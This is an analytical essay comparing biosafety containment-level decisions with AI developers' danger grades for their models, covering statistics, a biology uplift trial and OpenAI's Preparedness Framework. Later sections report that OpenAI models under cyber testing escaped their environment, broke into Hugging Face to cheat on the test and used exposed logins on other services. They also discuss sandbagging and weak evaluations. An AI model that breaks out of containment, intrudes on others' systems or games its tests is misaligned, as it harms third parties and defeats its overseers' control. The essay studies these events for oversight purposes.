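Kappa is stricter than simple agreement because it accounts for agreement expected by chance. Suppose two committees review the same 100 protocols, and each assigns BSL-3 to 20 of them and BSL-2 to the rest. They agree on 80 protocols, but if they had assigned levels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. To reach 0.60, they would have to agree on about 87 protocols.

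If committees often assigned different levels to the same protocol, many of those levels would have to be wrong, unless the guidance allowed either answer. But the disagreement wouldn't show whether the wrong levels were too high or too low. High agreement wouldn't show this either, because every committee in the country could have become used to approving BSL-2 for a procedure that warranted BSL-3.

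A trial could test for bias by having a third group of experts with no stake in the result classify the protocols after seeing all the evidence. The organisers could also compare committees at universities that have a BSL-3 laboratory with committees at universities that would have to build one. If the committees without a BSL-3 laboratory chose BSL-2 more often for the same protocols, the cost of building one would be a likely reason. The effect could be smaller in a trial than in practice, because committee members would know that no real laboratory depended on their answer.

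The 2025 dispute at NIH is the closest thing to a public test of agreement, since the staff and Memoli considered the same group of projects. But part of their disagreement was about what the question was, so a kappa calculated from their lists would be misleading.

### Permission to lower a level

These errors have not been measured well, but the rules for changing a level suggest which error is easier to make. A biosafety committee can raise a level on its own authority but currently has to ask NIH to lower one. The NIH draft would keep this difference for the most dangerous microbes and remove it for others.

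| Change to the containment level | Current rules | Draft of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise it | Committee decides | Committee decides |
| Lower it for a risk group 2 agent | NIH must approve | Committee decides |
| Lower it for a risk group 3 or 4 agent for the first time | NIH must approve | NIH must approve |
| Lower it for risk group 3 or 4 work that NIH has already approved at the lower level | NIH must approve | Committee decides |

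To lower containment for a risk group 3 virus for the first time, a committee would have to send NIH a description of the virus, any changes to it, and the planned experiments, along with its own risk assessment and data showing, for example, that the strain is weaker. NIH promises a timely response but sets no deadline.

Having to apply for permission to handle a weakened strain below BSL-3 encourages over-classification at universities that already have BSL-3 laboratories. At such a university, BSL-3 might add about $25,000 to a two-year project, and an investigator may prefer to pay that rather than assemble the data and wait for an answer. A university without a BSL-3 laboratory has far more reason to apply, because approval could save the whole project.

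NIH would publish the lower containment levels it approves, and a committee could then allow the same kind of work at those levels without asking NIH again. This should reduce unnecessary containment over time, but some universities may wait for another to apply first, because the first applicant would do the work for everyone else.

Other parts of the draft would change how much laboratories classify their own work. For a new or emerging agent with no established risk group or recommended containment level, NIH would set the containment level, and the committee could only add precautions. Laboratories would therefore lose their discretion where the evidence is thinnest and mistakes could be worst. By contrast, a single committee member could approve work with an unmodified risk group 2 microbe, which would save time but leave fewer people to check whether an investigator had left out a step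 that generates an aerosol.

The requirement to ask NIH may also be easier to avoid than it looks, because the draft still does not tie the biosafety level to the agent's risk group. A committee that starts at BSL-3 for a risk group 3 agent and moves down to BSL-2 clearly needs permission, but one that assesses the experiments and goes straight to BSL-2 might argue that it has not lowered the level, particularly where the federal biosafety manual gives no minimum for that procedure. NIH invited comments until 19 October 2026 on whether risk groups should remain the baseline for risk assessment, and its decision will affect how easily a committee can make that argument.

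## Which way AI developers' classifications have erred

AI developers publish the levels they assign to their most advanced models, but outsiders can check only a few of these levels against what people later learned about the models. These cases suggest that developers were cautious about biology in 2025 and slower to recognise dangerous cyber ability in 2026, when an OpenAI model with no published level played the main part in a break-in at another company.

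| Model | Hazard | Level assigned | Later evidence | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Biological weapons | ASL-3, as a precaution | Novices gained little from AI models of that period in a laboratory trial | Too high, if anything, but the evidence is weak |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Biological weapons | High, as a precaution | The same trial, which did not include this system | Unknown |
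| Gemini 3 Deep Think update (February 2026) | Several | Google relied on tests of an earlier model | No published tests of the update itself | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Cyberattacks | High | It took part in the break-in | Possibly too low |
| OpenAI's internal research model (July 2026) | Cyberattacks | None published | It played the main part in the break-in | Too low, if OpenAI treated it as High |
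| Astra (August to September 2026) | Cyberattacks | Possibly Critical, then Critical | Further tests supported the higher level | None apparent |

### Biology grades in 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could no longer rule out that the model could meaningfully help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, though it had not established this. Two months later, on similar grounds, OpenAI gave a High rating for biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer.

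A precautionary designation can turn out to be higher than necessary without having been a mistake. Suppose a developer assigns the higher level whenever it cannot rule out the danger, and does so for ten models that each have a 30 per cent chance of belonging there. On average, seven of them will turn out to belong at the lower level, but the developer made the right decision under its rule for all ten. It would have over-classified a model only if a careful assessor could have ruled out the danger at the time.

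The best public evidence of how much AI models of that period could help a novice comes from a trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with their safety classifiers turned off.

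Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Staff taught them laboratory safety but gave no technical help. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

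This result is weak evidence either way because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The chance of a statistically insignificant result was 64 per cent if AI doubled the odds and about 95 per cent if it made no difference. If someone had thought these two possibilities equally likely, learning only that the result was insignificant should raise their belief in "no difference" from 50 to about 60 per cent (0.95 ÷ 1.59).

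After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, to 2.62. They put the chance of any benefit at 85.5 per cent.

More detailed results also suggest a modest benefit. A larger share of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that a novice may not notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

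The trial does not prove that the 2025 grades were too high. Both grades depend on whether a model gives meaningful help, and neither company's framework defines that as a particular ratio. A 1.42-fold increase could matter, because if ten groups would have succeeded in making a weapon without AI, about four more would succeed with it.

The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some tasks. A determined group might have more time than the participants and more practice at getting useful answers from a model. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate "worst-case frontier risk".

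The trial cannot show whether either model was classified correctly. Participants could switch freely between models, so the results are an average across several models, with no separate success rate for Opus 4. ChatGPT agent was not one of the models they could use. Anthropic also could not have known the results when it activated ASL-3, because the trial ended three months later and the results came out the following February.

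Still, the results are some evidence against the more alarming predictions. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it, a ratio of 2.25. The statistical model's range for that ratio in the core sequence was 0.69 to 2.35, so an effect that large is possible but near the upper limit. Anthropic and OpenAI had claimed only that they could not rule out meaningful help. The trial would have refuted a claim that their models would turn most novices into competent virologists.

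The companies did not apply this caution evenly. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reviewed the test results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published to support their classifications. He points out that Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model than Opus 4, below ASL-3 without explaining how it made that decision. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be dangerous.

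OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, is a similar case. It matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was becoming less useful. OpenAI nevertheless kept it below High, describing its models as "on the cusp" of that level. If OpenAI had applied the standard it used for ChatGPT agent three months later, it would probably have rated o3 High too.

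ChatGPT agent's greater ability to act on a computer may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's safeguards were ready by July but not in April. Under OpenAI's framework, staff should start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. Once the safeguards exist, the higher grade is much less of a burden. The date of a precautionary grade may therefore depend partly on when engineers finish the safeguards, though the public reports don't show whether that happened here.

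### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for a way to cheat on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, took part alongside a more capable model that OpenAI had built only for internal research.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model has Critical cyber ability if it can build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker does not know about) "of all severity levels" for many well-defended systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy when given only a general goal.

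Soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that outside experts thought at least one of the models had met this definition. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the internal model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, said the same of the models, based on a plain reading of the text. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. All three work for organisations that monitor AI companies or press for AI safety, and they relied on what OpenAI had made public.

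Johnson conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. To count as Critical, the models might have needed to exploit a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control over the core of an operating system. But this objection applies only to the definition based on zero-day exploits. A model that devises a new attack from a general goal is Critical regardless of how severe the flaws it uses are. OpenAI could have answered that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, or that the attack was not new because it combined familiar techniques.

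OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the grade. In a 28 July update to its original disclosure, OpenAI (2026) promised to consider the incident under the Preparedness Framework once it finished its investigation. On 7 August, in its first announcement about Astra, the company said it had assessed previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", as High and not Critical. The announcement gave no reasons and did not mention the research model.

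The incident shows little about what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated through September, attributes the break-in primarily to the research model.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues, however, that earlier tests had already led people to expect this level of ability from GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, which tests models' cyber skills, had found that the model discovered several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model consistently took over a realistic simulated company network, a task the institute estimated would take human experts several working days.

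These results don't quite prove that GPT-5.6 Sol was Critical. Finding a flaw is only part of building a working attack, and results on a simulated network may not carry over to a real one. The High rating is therefore defensible if OpenAI required proof that the model had crossed the threshold. But OpenAI had used a lower standard in February, when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High without definitive evidence, and it used a lower standard again with Astra in August. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have ruled out Critical ability in GPT-5.6 Sol, so by that standard the model was probably under-classified.

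The case is stronger for the research model. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", so it had not graded the research model Critical by then. OpenAI's framework covers important agents that the company uses only internally if they substantially extend what AI systems can do. OpenAI may have thought a prototype under test was not yet covered, which would be an example of avoiding a level by defining the work as outside the category. The framework leaves such doubtful cases to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group.

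OpenAI may not have graded the research model before July, since the test was meant to measure its ability. After the incident, the company had much better evidence of that ability than a test score. It deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it, so a Critical grade would probably have made little difference to how OpenAI handled that model. But with such a grade, outsiders could have learned in July that OpenAI had already built a Critical model. The grade would also have triggered OpenAI's commitment, under its framework, to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

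OpenAI does not appear to have published a grade for the research model by mid-November. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. In August, it promised to "evolve" the framework. It then designated Astra under the existing definition, and does not appear to have published the promised replacement.

### Astra's grade before release

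OpenAI raised Astra's classification before releasing the model, from a precautionary designation in early August to a firm finding of Critical ability on 1 September. Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI cited Astra's score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while doing so.

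Experts also tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. The model found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. One attack gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system, which is close to the severe kind of flaw that Johnson thought the definition might require. OpenAI has been less specific publicly about how severe the flaws its models used in July were, which may be a reason to treat the cases differently.

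OpenAI's published examples for Astra cover only a few systems, but the definition requires "many", so OpenAI seems to have read its definition sensibly instead of literally. If it read the definition the same way for the research model, it would have trouble explaining why that model was not Critical.

Astra shows that a developer can assign its highest grade promptly and publicly, but OpenAI's incentives were unusual in August. It had already tightened its controls because of the Hugging Face incident, so the higher grade added less burden than it would have in June (a lower C in the decision rule). Regulators and journalists were also watching, which made a wrong low grade more likely to come to light (a higher d). We can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would have acted as quickly without the incident.

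### Ability, conduct and containment

OpenAI's grades measure what a model can do. Whether the model causes an incident also depends on what it tries to do and how well its surroundings contain it. If engineers accidentally leave a test environment connected to the internet, even a weak model can get out, so its escape would not show that its grade was too low.

The break-in at Hugging Face involved poor conduct and weak containment, but it also required considerable ability. Some of the other activity that OpenAI found in its review required much less. OpenAI's models had used publicly exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services. Almost anyone can use a password they have found, so these logins are very weak evidence that the models should have been classified as Critical, though they are good evidence of bad conduct.

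Epoch AI similarly separates the models' decision to attack Hugging Face, which it considers important in itself, from their ability to do so, which it argues was unsurprising. Its article also describes a case at the AI Security Institute in which a model facing an impossible cyber task tried to get into the systems running the test and set off a security alert. OpenAI first understood the July incident mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

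A more able model can also behave better. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra still has the higher grade, which is correct if grades measure ability. Good conduct matters when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient.

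OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to respect security restrictions, so the model may behave worse in situations the company did not anticipate. The test is therefore limited evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere.

The containment failure also raises the question of what OpenAI should classify. The company had turned off its deployment safeguards for the July test to measure the models' full cyber ability. It later found through testing that the safeguards it used for released models would have prevented the incident. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every training and inference run that used tools. It had concentrated on internal deployments and large reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest.

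OpenAI may therefore have underestimated the danger of the test as well as that of the model. Biosafety committees routinely consider both the microbe and the procedure. OpenAI's framework assigns levels to models but has no comparable scale for the experiments staff run on them. A model correctly rated High could still be very dangerous in an experiment that removes its restraints and asks it to attack things.

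### How weak tests hide ability

Stein-Perlman's review covers the quality of the companies' testing as well as their explanations. He gives three cases in which a model's score rose sharply after someone improved the elicitation or allowed more attempts, including one on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

| Test | Company's first score | Score with better elicitation or more attempts |
|---|---|---|
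| Some cyber tests of a Meta model | 5% | 100% |
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research ability | About 0.15 | About 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench | 0.21 | 0.51 |

Other researchers obtained the higher Meta score by repeating the company's tests. METR obtained the higher RE-Bench score before Anthropic ran its own test, and Anthropic has warned that the two scores are not directly comparable. Google DeepMind itself changed its score by giving the model credit for several attempts instead of one.

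The Anthropic case shows how much elicitation can matter. Anthropic's own score rose by only 0.03, to 0.24, from Claude Sonnet 3.6 to Sonnet 3.7, but METR's score for Sonnet 3.6 was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's. If the danger threshold had been 0.5, Anthropic would have thought Sonnet 3.7 was less than halfway to it. If METR's method had also added 0.30 to Sonnet 3.7's score, the result would have been 0.54, above the threshold.

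Stein-Perlman says that he cherry-picked these examples because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that elicitation can be badly inadequate, but not how often it is. He also notes that the Meta model did not have dangerous cyber ability, so Meta had assigned it the right level, although its reason for doing so was wrong.

Weak elicitation can only make a model look less able, so OpenAI's framework treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower bound". A developer can compensate by leaving a wide margin below the threshold or by assigning the higher level as a precaution. A model may also deliberately perform badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, its framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

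Other faults in a test can make a model look more capable than it is. A model that has seen the answers in training may score well without having the skill. One that steals the answers, as OpenAI's models tried to do in July, could also get a misleadingly high score. These errors could lead a developer to over-classify a model, though in the July case the method of cheating was itself strong evidence of ability.

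Stein-Perlman also complains that companies often do not explain why their results mean a model is safe. OpenAI wrote that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional hacking puzzles but did not say what score would be sufficient. Its Deep Research system had solved 70 per cent of the puzzles. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice biology tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the model with human experts. Anthropic said Sonnet 3.7 scored too well on one biology test for the test to rule out danger, then reported the same test for its next models without repeating the warning.

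These omissions don't prove the grades were wrong. The companies may have had better evidence than they published, and Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to support its conclusion. But an outsider could not check the grades from the reports. And a company that has not said in advance which score counts as dangerous can decide, after seeing its model's score, that the score isn't dangerous.

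Reports from 2026 are better in some respects. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI named the cyber tests that a model must pass before it counts as High. For Astra, it used a new test to check for contamination and added attacks on real software. In its card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic compared scientists' work with the time it would have taken them without the model, which is closer to the threat than a multiple-choice quiz.

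The companies are still reluctant to say what result would change a grade. thezvi asked what higher number would have put Mythos 5.2 over the threshold, which is essentially what Stein-Perlman had asked more than a year earlier. Fixed numbers have disadvantages, since a test can become outdated within months, but a company could publish a provisional number and explain any later change.

Even a good test is of little use if the company runs it on a different model from the one it releases. Google first defended its February 2026 Deep Think update by saying that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied. The update had more than doubled the older model's score on ARC-AGI-2, a large enough gain to call for new evaluations under Google's framework. Google later said it had run some.

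ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract reasoning puzzles, so a higher score does not show that Deep Think had become dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. Google's additional tests may have been thorough and reassuring, but the company apparently did not publish the results before users gained access. Gallagher, who reported the exchange, was writing for the Midas Project, a critic of the AI companies, though she included Google's replies. Her account is good evidence of a gap in Google's disclosure, but only weak evidence that it under-classified the model.

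### Why biology came before cyber

OpenAI first rated a model High for biology in July 2025 and for cybersecurity in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reports that Sam Altman announced the cybersecurity rating before the release and said that OpenAI would begin with restrictions to prevent crime.

The models may have become dangerous in biology first, but the definitions also make a later High grade for cyber likely. A model is High for biology if it helps a novice meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. The definition of High for cyber is mostly about automation, such as carrying out a whole attack or finding and exploiting useful flaws. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, called that threshold "pretty vague" and warned that AI might greatly increase human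 hackers' abilities before it automated their work. A model could give hackers that help and still fall below High for cyber, whereas similar help to a novice in biology would count as High.

Developers also get evidence much faster in cybersecurity than in biology, because they can run a hacking test on a computer and see whether the attack worked. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months to publish, by which time the companies had released stronger models. A developer worried about biology may have to guess or take precautions before it has a result. In cybersecurity it can wait for one, which is reasonable if its tests are good but risky if weak elicitation makes the model look harmless.

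The commercial cost of the higher grade may have mattered too. Models that program well also tend to be good at finding flaws in programs, and many customers pay for programming. A strict cyber filter is therefore likely to interfere with more ordinary business than a filter for dangerous biology, which gives developers more reason to delay the cyber grade. No published evidence shows that OpenAI delayed a grade for this reason, and it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as soon as the model passed all three tests, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous.

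The evidence that cyber grades come late is stronger for Critical than for High. The same commentary described the Critical threshold as "extremely high" when OpenAI adopted it. With only two grades on the scale, a new model can be much more dangerous than an earlier one and still receive the same grade. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol the same grade, although Epoch AI's index of cyber ability puts GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend.

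Anthropic assigns no comparable cyber grade because the main table in its policy has no cyber threshold. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios. A count of mistaken cyber grades would still include none from Anthropic, regardless of what those models could do.
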